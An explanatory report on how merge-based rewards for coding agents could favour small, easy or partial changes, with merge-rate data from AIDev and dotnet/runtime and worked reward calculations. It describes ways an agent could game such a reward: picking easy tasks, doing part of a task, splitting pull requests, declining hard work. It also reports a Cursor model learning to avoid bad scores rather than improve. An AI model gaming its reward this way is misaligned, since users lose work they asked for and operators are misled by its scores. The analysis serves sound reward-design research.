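# Bias toward small and easy changes when coding agents are rewarded for merges

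## How a merge decision becomes a reward

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository (a project's code and its history), edits files, runs tests and can open pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the project or close without merging. Agents open many pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, that contained 2.7 million.

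Each merge decision records whether someone responsible for the code was willing to accept the change. Developers can turn that record into a merge reward, a training or evaluation score that depends on whether maintainers merge the agent's pull request. But maintainers often merge small, routine changes more readily than large or difficult ones. A reward that counts merges may therefore encourage an agent to do less, split its work into smaller pull requests, or work where changes are easily accepted.

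### One task, from request to number

Qi and colleagues reconstruct a typical case. Someone at Cal.com, which makes open-source scheduling software, asked the coding agent Devin to speed up a function that took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. Devin replaced a nested loop with a faster lookup, added a check that skips duplicate slots, improved the search for slot boundaries and wrote a performance test. The pull request added 86 lines and deleted 24, so its change size (lines added plus lines deleted) was 110. According to its description, the running time fell from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds.

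Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the pull request opened. Nobody reported running the measurement again.

Suppose the agent's operator, the company that trains or deploys it, had been using a merge reward. The simplest version would record 1 for this pull request, or 0 if the maintainers had closed it instead. The 1 does not reflect the six seconds, the 110 lines or whether the claimed speed-up is real. A pull request still awaiting a decision has no score, so the operator must choose whether to wait for it, drop it or count it as a failure.

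Reinforcement learning uses such numbers to change a model's behaviour. The model being trained is called the policy, and one can think of it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The policy produces outputs, a scorer gives each one a score, called the reward, and an optimiser slowly adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Lambert describes this cycle for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

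Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the standard formula for that shift:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, s for the situation, a for the action, π for the policy and R for the reward. Training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If R is 1 for any merge, a merged spelling correction gets the same reward as a merged redesign of the payment system.

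The same post uses a small example to show how a reward can teach a model to stay silent. Cursor sells a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, but as one would expect from the example, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate.

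For autocomplete that is a good result, since a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. It is less obviously good for an agent that works on assigned issues, because the tasks with a low chance of acceptance include the hard ones, which the project may still need somebody to attempt.

### What a merge leaves out

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The Qwen Team (2026) applies this to the training of coding agents in *The Verification Horizon*. Tests, rubrics and learned scorers are all proxies for what the user wants. The team argues that a model in training learns both to satisfy the proxy and to exploit the cases where it differs from what the user wants, so the gap between the two widens.

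A merge shows that reviewers found a change acceptable, but not how much of the needed work it did. This would matter even if every reviewer were careful and every merged line correct, because reviewers can reasonably accept a correct change that does only a tenth of the work.

A merge is also weak evidence that a speed-up works, even before anyone optimises for merges. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen met the study's criterion for delivering the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small and includes only fixes that also changed a test, so it does not give a failure rate for agents' merges in general.

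Closures are no easier to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as duplication, inactivity or being superseded by later work, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% needed feedback or commits from reviewers first. An operator who scores rejections as 0 and merges as 1 therefore penalizes the agent for workflow problems and gives it full credit for work that reviewers helped fix.

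Some of this is noise. If maintainers closed one in five pull requests at random, training would need more data, but it would not favour one kind of work over another. Reward designers should worry about error that correlates with something the agent or its operator can vary, such as the size of a change or the choice of project.

### Four routes to a higher score

A coding agent can get more merges without doing more useful work in at least four ways. The table applies each to the Cal.com task. These variations are hypothetical, because Devin did the whole job in one pull request.

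| Route | What it would look like here | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose easier tasks | Correct the documentation and leave the slow function alone | The user who assigns the work; the agent, if it picks from a backlog or may decline; the operator, when selecting training tasks |
| Do part of a task | Add only the check for duplicate slots | The agent |
| Split the work | Open separate pull requests for the lookup, the duplicate check, the boundary search and the test | The agent; the operator decides whether each piece earns its own credit |
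| Choose a lenient repository | Offer performance fixes to a project that merges nearly everything | The user or the operator; the agent, if it is free to look for projects |

Agents often don't control task selection, the choice of which tasks are attempted. In the formula above, the policy sets the probabilities of actions, but users supply the situations. If a user assigns every issue, training cannot teach the agent to pick easier ones, though it can still teach the agent to decline, stall or attempt less. The agent's merge rate (merged pull requests divided by those merged or closed unmerged) can also rise just because users learn which tasks to give it. That rise could be considerable, since *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that, across the agents it covers, 84% of documentation pull requests were merged, compared with 55% of those meant to improve performance.

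By contrast, a partial fix is almost entirely the agent's doing, because the user asked for the whole task and the agent did only the part most likely to be accepted. The more carefully the reviewer compares the change with the original request, the more likely they are to notice the missing part.

Artificial splitting means dividing one piece of work into several pull requests to gain credit, with no benefit to review or safety. Reviewers often ask for smaller pull requests for good reasons, so an agent that splits its work into four may be following sound practice. Counting pull requests is therefore not enough to identify artificial splitting.

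Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for agents' performance fixes rose from 33% to 84% with the repository's earlier merge rate for other agent pull requests. They did not detect a comparable difference in the coded content of the fixes. The data are observational, and a project may merge more because it receives better work. An operator who wanted a higher score might still be tempted to choose lenient projects.

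The agent doesn't need to intend any of this, and an operator can bias training toward small changes without using a merge reward. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about two million pull requests as training text. They discarded unmerged and documentation-only ones, then kept those that modified at most five core source files, because such changes are self-contained and easier to learn from. That limit and the other final filters reduced the average number of modified files from 3.0 to 1.7. Anyone who finds that a model favours small edits should check the training data before attributing the preference to the reward.

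### Training, ranking and paying

Merge outcomes have three quite different uses, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

When an operator trains a model on merges, its weights change so that habits that earned merges become more frequent. Using merges to rank products doesn't change the weights, but it can still shift behaviour indirectly, because a vendor who wants to rank higher can change the product's defaults or steer customers toward tasks that are likely to end in a merge. When a company or bounty programme pays contributors per merged pull request, the incentive acts on people, who can read the rules, compare projects and plan ahead.

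Rankings are the most visible of the three, but they vary with the sample and method. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* measures the share of each agent's pull requests in its sample that were merged. OpenAI's Codex ranks first at 82.59%, Claude Code is at 59.04%, and GitHub's Copilot is last at 43.04%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates merge probabilities with a regression model and puts Claude first at 84.3%, ahead of Codex at 73.5%, with Devin last at 43%.

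The reasons for rejection also differ between agents. Among the rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, clear agent failures accounted for 47.8% of Codex's rejections but only 24.2% of Devin's, which more often had workflow causes. A buyer who compares raw merge rates is partly comparing the projects in which people use each agent.

### What developers say they train on

Several developers have described training on the reactions of real users. None of the disclosures below describes a reward that consists of merges.

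Cursor's Tab model learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's agent model. Cursor serves a version to users, converts their responses into reward, and can ship an updated version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the retrained model raised a measure labelled "Agent edit persists in codebase" by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor reports persistence as a test result and says that part of the reward comes from the model's edits, but it does not say that persistence is that part. It also reports cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores rather than do better work.

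Merging is different from the persistence of edits, though the two are easily confused. An edit can persist in a programmer's own copy of the code even if nobody opens a pull request. Maintainers can also merge a pull request after a colleague has rewritten everything the agent contributed, so the merge counts as a success even though none of the agent's code remains. Different people may also make the two decisions. The person who keeps or deletes an edit is usually the one who asked for it, while the maintainer who merges the pull request may never have interacted with the agent.

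Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that when several conversations with an agent feed one pull request, a merge label gives them all the same credit, including those whose work somebody later overwrote. Code survival, the share of agent-written code still present at a specified later point such as the final merged change, can distinguish between these conversations. In the study's records of real use, only 6% of the units of agent work had a merge label and only 4% had a survival label.

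The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, used feedback from conversations instead. It collected 125,528 work sessions between in-house senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approving, disapproving or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% disapproving and 3.5% approving. The team also uses merged pull requests in training. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that takes a merged pull request, separates the fix from its tests, restores the repository to its earlier state and rewards the model when its own fix passes those tests. The human decision to merge is therefore used to select the task, not to set the reward.

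Over three months, Meta's engineers accepted and landed (Meta's equivalent of merging) 25.5% of nearly 1,600 changes from an internal repair agent, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). Meta tracked this figure to monitor the agent in production and did not present it as a training reward.

### The missing experiment

Five searches of preprints and two of the wider web, made up to October 2026, found no published experiment that trained a coding agent on merges alone and measured how this affected the tasks it chose or the size of its changes. The searches did not cover disclosures by GitHub, OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company can train on merges without announcing it.

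Most research on rewards for coding agents has studied signals other than merges. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published from 2018 to 2025. Its overview of ten families of tasks lists rewards based on running tests, similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality, test coverage and learned preferences, but no merge reward. In the nearest published work, Wang and colleagues trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, on merge or survival labels. When they tested agents fine-tuned on selected work, they measured solved benchmark problems but did not examine task choice or change size.

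The claim that a merge reward would make an agent do smaller and easier work is still a prediction. To test it directly, researchers would train two copies of one agent, reward one for merges and the other for finished tasks, and then offer both the same backlog. Nobody has published such a test, possibly because real maintainers would have to supply as many merges as training requires.

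## Measuring whether smaller and easier changes are merged more often

The prediction that a merge reward favours small, easy work assumes that maintainers merge such work more often. Auditors can check this assumption without training a model, because the merge records of open-source projects are public. Merge rates in these records differ, but their relation to size is weaker and less regular than one might expect, and pooling data from several agents can reverse which of two task types has the higher merge rate.

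### Setting up the comparison

An auditor has to decide which pull requests to count, and this choice can affect a merge rate more than size does. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* uses all 33,596 pull requests in a part of AIDev limited to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). It counts pull requests that are still open as not merged, which gives merge rates of 43.0% for Copilot and 82.6% for Codex. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same pull requests but keeps only the 7,156 that are closed, come from repositories with permissive licences, and have a review or comment from someone other than their creator. In this subset, Copilot's rate is 68.0% and Codex's is 77.9%, so Codex's lead shrinks from 40 points to 10.

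The merge rate excludes pull requests that are still undecided. The auditor should report how many there are in each size band, because large changes may wait longer and undecided pull requests may end up being merged at a different rate from decided ones.

The next step is to tabulate merge rates by size and by task type. The tables should group sizes into bands or use a log scale, because agents' changes range from one line to many thousands and a plain average mostly reflects the largest. Pull requests with no changed lines need their own row.

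Finally, the auditor compares pull requests from the same agent in the same repository, since projects differ in how readily they merge anything. With enough data, a logistic regression can do all of this at once:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α(agent, repository) + β · log₁₀(size) + γ(task type) + τ(quarter)

p is the chance that maintainers merge the pull request, and α is a separate baseline for each pairing of agent and repository. The terms γ and τ adjust for task type and calendar quarter. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds of a merge when a pull request is ten times larger and the other terms stay the same. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* fits a simpler model, with terms for agent, quarter and repository but none for size or task type. To test whether the differences between task types narrow as agents improve, an analyst would add task type to that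 model and let its effect vary by quarter.

### One agent in one repository

In May 2025, engineers on Microsoft's .NET team began assigning work to Copilot's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the .NET runtime and its libraries. By 22 March 2026, the agent had opened 878 pull requests there. Microsoft reports that maintainers merged 535, closed 253 and had yet to decide on 90, so the merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9% (535/788). Because the data cover one agent and one repository, differences between agents or repositories can't explain a difference in merge rate between size bands.

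| Lines changed | Decided | Still open | Merge rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 3 | 0.0% | |
| 1–10 | 160 | 10 | 80.0% | 73–85% |
| 11–50 | 195 | 27 | 76.9% | 71–82% |
| 51–100 | 104 | 16 | 75.0% | 66–82% |
| 101–500 | 197 | 18 | 64.0% | 57–70% |
| 501–1,000 | 44 | 7 | 68.2% | 53–80% |
| Above 1,000 | 32 | 9 | 71.9% | 55–84% |

The counts and rates come from Microsoft. The intervals are calculated from these using Wilson's method, which assumes the pull requests are independent.

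The merge rate falls from 80.0% for the smallest changes to 64.0% at 101–500 lines, then rises to 71.9% above 1,000. Microsoft suggests that the largest changes do better because they tend to be carefully scoped mechanical jobs, such as updating generated code or adding tests. That is plausible, but the top band has only 32 decided pull requests, so the rise could also be chance. The evidence for a drop around 100 lines is stronger. Maintainers merged 77.6% of changes of 1–100 lines and 65.6% of longer ones, a difference of 12 points with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the 100-line cutoff was chosen after looking at the table.

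The open pull requests affect the merge rate most for changes above 1,000 lines, at the bottom of the table. Nine of these 41 changes (22%) were still open, compared with ten of the 170 smallest (6%). The merge rate for the largest changes would drop to 56% if maintainers closed all nine without merging them, and rise to 78% if they merged them all.

In most of the 56 closed pull requests with no changed lines, either the developer abandoned the task before the agent began coding or the agent found that earlier work had already resolved the issue. The overall merge rate without them is 73.1%. Including them in the smallest size band would make small changes look much less likely to be merged than they are.

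Size is also a poor measure of difficulty. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent traced a subtle bug in a regular-expression engine and submitted a one-line fix with tests. The engineer who assigned it thought finding the bug by hand would have taken him hours, perhaps a day. In another, the agent removed obsolete compiler conditions from 112 files, adding 316 lines and deleting 2,404, and the same engineer estimated that doing this by hand would take a couple of tedious hours. Tests also add to a change's size, and they made up 65.7% of the lines that the agent's merged pull requests added. A long change may be a short fix with thorough tests, so an auditor should count production code and test code separately.

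### Size across many projects

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* compares the sizes of merged and unmerged pull requests using Cliff's delta (δ). Across all pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, δ is the share in which the merged one is larger minus the share in which it is smaller. For lines changed, δ is −0.17, which means that the unmerged pull request is larger in about 58% of pairs, ignoring ties. For the number of files, δ is −0.10, or about 55% of pairs. Unmerged pull requests therefore tend to be larger, but size is a weak predictor of whether any single pull request will be merged.

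The regression in the same study is harder to use because the text and the reported coefficient contradict each other. According to the text, each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, which would divide the odds by more than 20,000 over a thousand lines. The reported coefficient is −2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per line, which would lower the odds by only about 0.3% over a thousand lines.

The tiny coefficient doesn't show that size is unimportant. The model uses raw line counts, so a few enormous changes can flatten the slope. It also holds the number of failed automatic checks constant, so the coefficient leaves out any effect size has by causing those failures.

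Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, find that larger changes have lower odds of being merged, even after controlling for the agent's identity and for how much reviewers engaged with the pull request. Controlling for engagement may hide part of the relation, because size might lower the odds of a merge partly by discouraging reviewers from reading the change.

Destefanis and colleagues examined each agent separately in *The Dose Makes the Agent* (2026). They found that every agent's larger changes were less likely to be merged, according to Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). The overall link between size and merging therefore can't be explained only by agents with low merge rates also writing longer changes.

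Larger pull requests are not always merged less often. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that pull requests with tests are larger than those without, yet are merged at similar rates. Test code may be easy to accept, or agents may write tests for work that was going to succeed anyway.

### Task type

The differences between task types are larger than those between size bands. The table compares the dotnet/runtime figures with those of Pinna and colleagues, whose data cover five agents and many repositories.

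| Task type | dotnet/runtime pull requests | dotnet/runtime merge rate | Pinna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% | |
| Chores (routine maintenance) | | | 84.0% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Bug fix | 317 | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% | 82.1% |
| Update or upgrade | 44 | 67.4% | |
| Feature | 131 | 64.5% | 66.1% |
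| Performance | 46 | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Leaving aside "other", performance work has the lowest merge rate in both columns, 29 points below chores in Pinna and colleagues' data and 30 points below cleanup in dotnet/runtime. The ranking of the remaining task types varies more between datasets. Documentation is among the easiest work to get merged across AIDev but only average in dotnet/runtime, while testing does well in dotnet/runtime and poorly in AIDev. An auditor therefore can't apply one dataset's list of easy task types to another project.

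A low merge rate may also reflect stricter requirements. The .NET team refuses to merge any performance change without benchmark results, whoever wrote it, and Microsoft says the agent struggled to run and interpret benchmarks. An agent could write equally good code for a cleanup and an optimisation and still have its optimisations merged less often.

The counts in the dotnet/runtime table include open pull requests, but the rates don't. The table also includes pull requests with no changed lines, 56 of which were closed. At most 23 of those 56 can be in "Other", so at least 33 must be in the named categories, where they lower the merge rate even though no reviewer rejected any code.

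Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in acceptance. Documentation fits this claim, since every agent's acceptance rate for it is above 79%. For bug fixes, the choice of agent matters more. Codex has a rate of 83.0% and Devin 45.6%, a gap wider than the 29 points between the easiest and hardest task types. They measure this difference with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and get 0.39, which they class as medium. Of their 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same task type, six pass the corrected significance threshold, five of them for bug fixes. The tests treat pull requests from one repository as independent, which makes significant results too easy to obtain.

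Neither set of figures breaks down results by both task type and size. Performance changes might fail because they are hard, because they are long, or because reviewers hold them to a stricter standard. An auditor needs merge rates by size within each task type to begin to tell these explanations apart.

### How pooling agents can reverse the answer

The results in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* contain an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation holds within every group but reverses in the combined data.

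| Agent | Features merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81% of 10,019 | 82% of 4,338 |
| Copilot | 38% of 1,661 | 42% of 1,993 |
| Cursor | 60% of 616 | 68% of 411 |
| All three | 74% of 12,296 | 69% of 6,742 |

Each of these agents has a higher merge rate for bug fixes than for features, but when the three are combined in the bottom row, the rate is 5 percentage points higher for features. This is because Codex, which has the highest merge rates, wrote 81% of the features but only 64% of the fixes, while Copilot, which has the lowest, wrote 14% of the features and 30% of the fixes. The gap in the bottom row therefore mostly reflects the difference between Codex and Copilot.

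Someone designing a reward from the bottom row would conclude that bug fixes are harder and reward them more. For these three agents, that would further favor bug fixes, which already merge more often. Which type is easier depends on the agent, though, because the other two agents in the study don't fit this pattern. Claude Code's merge rate is 57% for both types, and Devin's is 54% for features and 43% for fixes.

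Codex has a similar effect on other pooled results because it accounts for so many of the pull requests. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) covers 71,677 pull requests from six agents. The pooled gap between co-authored pull requests and the rest is −21.8 percentage points with Codex included and +23.7 without it.

Comparing task types within each agent avoids the reversal, and so does recalculating every agent's merge rate for the same mix of tasks. Neither method corrects for choices that users make before the agent starts.

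### Choices made before anyone reviews the code

Maintainers chose which tasks to give the agent for every pull request in the dotnet/runtime table. Microsoft says that they mostly chose bounded tasks and were cautious about assigning native code (the C++ parts of the runtime). It warns that the merge rates for native code are deceptively high because they come from a few carefully selected tasks.

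This selection can distort the size comparison in either direction. If maintainers give the agent large jobs only when the work is mechanical, large changes will look easier than they would under random assignment. If they write careful issues for small bugs and use the agent to explore large, half-formed ideas, large changes will look harder. The .NET engineers describe both mechanical large jobs and exploratory assignments, where they decided only after reviewing the agent's work that the approach was wrong or the change unnecessary. While reviewing a proposed change to the regular-expression parser, one engineer also saw from the tests the agent had to alter that the existing behaviour was deliberate. The engineer closed the pull request and the issue, and considered the time well spent.

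Maintainers also choose which of the agent's pull requests to help finish. In dotnet/runtime, the merge rate for the agent's pull requests was 86.2% when people added their own commits and 55.1% when they didn't. People presumably put that effort into changes they already wanted. If they are more willing to finish some sizes or types of change than others, the merge rates will make the agent appear more successful at those changes.

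Another problem is that tools differ in how many failed attempts they make public. Copilot's agent opens a pull request before writing any code, so a failed attempt leaves a closed pull request. With a tool that runs on the developer's own machine, the user can try several times and open a pull request only for a good result.

Suppose an agent makes 100 small attempts, of which 80 are good, and 100 large ones, of which 50 are good, and maintainers merge exactly the good ones. If every attempt becomes a pull request, the merge rates are 80% for small changes and 50% for large ones. Now suppose users privately discard 40 of the 50 bad large attempts but none of the small ones. The public merge rates are then 80% for small changes and 83% (50 of 60) for large ones. Small changes no longer have the higher merge rate, even though the agent still fails at half of the large tasks.

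Several findings suggest that much of the deciding does happen early, or at least in private:

- Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter was also the person who merged in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, against 57.6% of merged human ones.
- Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study in which a single developer read, corrected and merged the agent's code in 78.9% of cases.
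- *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 9.6% of agents' pull requests reached a merge within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment. For people's pull requests the figure was 2.9%. The study notes that part of the difference between the two groups may arise before review begins.

A pull request merged two minutes after it was opened is very unlikely to have been read carefully in that time. The user may have already decided to accept the change on their own machine, or may not have inspected it at all, and the public data can't distinguish these cases. An auditor with access to the operator's logs should therefore count all attempts, including those that never became pull requests.

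### Why a larger change might fail more often

If a difference remains after all these comparisons, it has at least four possible explanations. They lead to different predictions about what would happen if an agent submitted only part of the same work.

| Possible cause | Effect of submitting a smaller part | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Review burden | Acceptance may rise, since there is less to read | Waiting time, and comments about length |
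| Merge conflicts | Acceptance may rise, since the change overlaps with fewer others | Conflicts at each stage, and files touched |
| More errors | Acceptance rises if the omitted part contained the errors | Failed checks and the lines that caused them |
| Vague task | Little change, since the request is as vague as before | A rating of the issue made before work starts |

There is only a little direct evidence for review burden. One reviewer quoted in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The study found that 228 of the 600 rejected pull requests in its sample had no meaningful human interaction, but it doesn't report whether these were larger than the rest. At Microsoft, an engineer opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight and estimated that they created 5 to 9 hours of review work for his colleagues.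 Three were still open a week later, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them. That delay came from the number of pull requests as well as their size, so splitting the work into smaller pull requests might not reduce it.

A merge conflict arises when somebody changes the same lines in the main branch while a pull request is waiting, so the two versions can't be combined automatically. The risk should grow with the number of files changed and the length of the wait. If each file has a chance q per day of a conflicting edit, a change to k files that waits t days has a conflict with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(kt). With q at 0.5%, two files over two days give a risk of 2%, and twenty files over a week give about 50%. These inputs are invented, and real edits cluster in busy files. Researchers measuring this for agents would have to record conflicts separately. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*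 has no separate rejection category for them. It quotes a reviewer who told Copilot to fix the conflicts or close the pull request, but as an example of a failed check.

The evidence for errors is better. Failed checks separate merged from unmerged pull requests more clearly than size does (δ is −0.24), and each additional failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. Among the 600 rejections, the study attributes 99 to failed checks or tests and 19 to incorrect code. Longer changes give an agent more places to make a mistake, but the risk can't be the same for every line. If each line had a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal error, 90% of 100-line changes would have none, but only 37% of 1,000-line changes would. The dotnet/runtime merge rate above 1,000 lines was 71.9%, presumably because many of those lines were repetitive or because people fixed the errors during review.

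Microsoft mainly attributes the lower merge rate of larger changes to vague tasks. It concludes that scope matters more than size, and that a well-scoped task ending in 50 lines succeeds more reliably than a vague one ending in 200. This is an experienced maintainer's judgement, since the data don't measure how clear each task was. In one of his examples, a request to use a Windows cryptography library for an internal hashing function took more than 20 commits, needed architectural decisions that the agent handled badly, and ended in a closed pull request. If unclear requests lead to both sprawling code and rejection, size and rejection will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

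In dotnet/runtime, 84.7% of cleanup changes were merged, compared with 54.5% of performance changes. As long as those rates held, an agent or operator that can choose between tasks could expect more merges by replacing a performance task with a cleanup task. A reward for merges would therefore favor cleanup, whether the gap came from difficulty, strict reviewers or careful assignment.

The same figures don't measure how much an agent would gain by shrinking a given change. The 76.9% merge rate for 11–50 lines comes mostly from tasks that needed about that much code. Writing only 40 lines for a task that needs 300 doesn't give the agent that merge rate, and 15 of the 600 rejections above were for incomplete implementations. Yoshioka and colleagues encourage maintainers to break work into smaller tasks for agents. That may be good advice, but comparing small pull requests with large ones can't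 show whether it is, because the two groups contain different work. To test it, researchers would have to randomly choose which tasks from the same set the agent submits whole and which in part.

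## Calculating which behaviour a merge reward pays for

Merge rates show which work maintainers accept. The incentive also depends on how the operator turns merges into a score and on what the agent can choose. A designer can work out both on paper before training.

### Four ways to count merges

This example uses two invented tasks. The easy one merges with probability 0.80, takes one hour of computing time and is worth 1 to the project. The hard one merges with probability 0.64, takes five hours and is worth 10. An unmerged attempt is worth nothing.

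| Reward | Easy task | Hard task | Another attempt raises the score if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of merges | 0.80 per attempt | 0.64 per attempt | it has any chance of a merge |
| Merge rate | 80% | 64% | its merge probability is above the current rate |
| Merges per hour of compute | 0.80 | 0.128 | its merges per hour are above the current average |
| +1 for a merge, −3 for a rejection | +0.20 per attempt | −0.44 per attempt | its merge probability is above 75% |
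| For comparison: value per hour | 0.80 | 1.28 | its value per hour is above the current average |

The hard task produces 60% more value per hour, but all four rewards are higher for the easy task. In 40 hours, the agent can expect 32 merges with a total value of 32 from easy tasks, or about 5 merges with a total value of 51 from hard ones.

With unlimited time, a reward that counts merges would not discourage hard tasks, because a rejection carries no penalty and the agent could try both hard and easy ones. Under a fixed budget of hours, each hard attempt displaces five easy ones, which would have produced four merges, so the count ranks tasks just as merges per hour does. A bare count also encourages the agent to open pull requests that have almost no chance of success and leave reviewers to deal with them.

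Rewarding an agent for its merge rate discourages hopeless attempts, but it also discourages useful ones. If maintainers have merged 40 of an agent's 50 decided pull requests, its rate is 80%. One more attempt at the hard task lowers the expected rate to 79.7% (40.64/51), even though the project can expect to gain 6.4 from it. An agent that maximises its rate stops attempting tasks whose chance of merging is below its average. This raises the average, so more tasks fall below it, until the agent does only the kind of work that merges most often. It also has no reason to do much of that work, since one merge out of one scores the same as a hundred out of a hundred.

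Dividing the merge reward by compute adds a preference for quick work. The hard task would have to take 48 minutes instead of five hours to match the easy one on merges per hour. Operators have good reason to count compute because they pay for it, but they then need to count the value of each task too. The hard task is the better use of an hour if it is worth more than 6.25 times as much as the easy one.

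### When an attempt pays

A penalty for rejections creates an explicit threshold. Let the reward be +1 for a merge, −c for a rejection and 0 for making no attempt, and let p be the chance of a merge. An attempt has a higher expected reward than no attempt when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > c/(1 + c).

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%. Jain's autocomplete example uses the same rule with a penalty c of one third, which gives a 25% threshold. For question answering, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) chooses a confidence threshold t first, then sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so that answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

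In the invented example, the expected reward for attempting the hard task becomes negative once the penalty c exceeds 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. For the easy task, this happens once c exceeds 4. Between those two values, the agent does best by attempting only easy tasks. The calculation doesn't include the task's value, so an agent following this reward would decline the hard task even if it were worth 1,000. If a merge earned the task's value v instead of 1, a task would be worth attempting when its merge probability exceeded c/(v + c). With c at 3 and v at 10, that threshold is about 23%.

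Some penalty is reasonable because reviewers spend time on pull requests that they reject. If a rejected pull request wastes half an hour and a merged one saves two hours, the penalty c should be 0.25 and the threshold 20%. A product may also be designed to decline some tasks. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes a bug-fixing agent in a Google environment that filters out bugs it is unlikely to fix, so that developers see fewer bad patches. The designer should worry if the penalty is larger than the real harm of a rejection, perhaps because someone chose it to make the merge rate look good.

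The threshold describes the best response to the reward, but training may not produce that response. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on factual questions with a reward of this form. The reward favoured abstaining when the model was unsure, but the model still had to estimate its own chance of being right accurately, and none of the training variations they compared brought consistent gains. The runs were short, with 504 questions each. On one of the two datasets, a separate model that decided which answers to release did better, raising the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cutting errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

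Merely stating the threshold in the prompt has even less effect on small open models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained by less than one percentage point. Moon also cites a finding that reinforcement learning can drive a model to abstain from everything. This could happen to a coding agent. If it merges half its early attempts and c is 3, its average reward per attempt is −1, so it learns to decline, and once it declines every task, it collects no evidence that it has improved.

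Both studies concern factual questions, which have fixed answers. A coding agent would have to predict both the quality of its code and the maintainers' decision, which seems harder.

### Why assigned tasks don't teach avoidance

Since easy tasks earn more reward on average, one might expect any training on merges to push the agent toward them. Whether it does depends on who chooses the tasks. Suppose users assign every task and the agent controls only how it does the work. Its average reward is

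J(θ) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)

The symbols are those of the earlier training formula, and each situation s is now an assigned task. P(s) is the share of assignments that are task s. Users decide this share, so it doesn't depend on the weights θ. Training can therefore raise J only by changing what the agent does once it has a task, not by making easy tasks more common.

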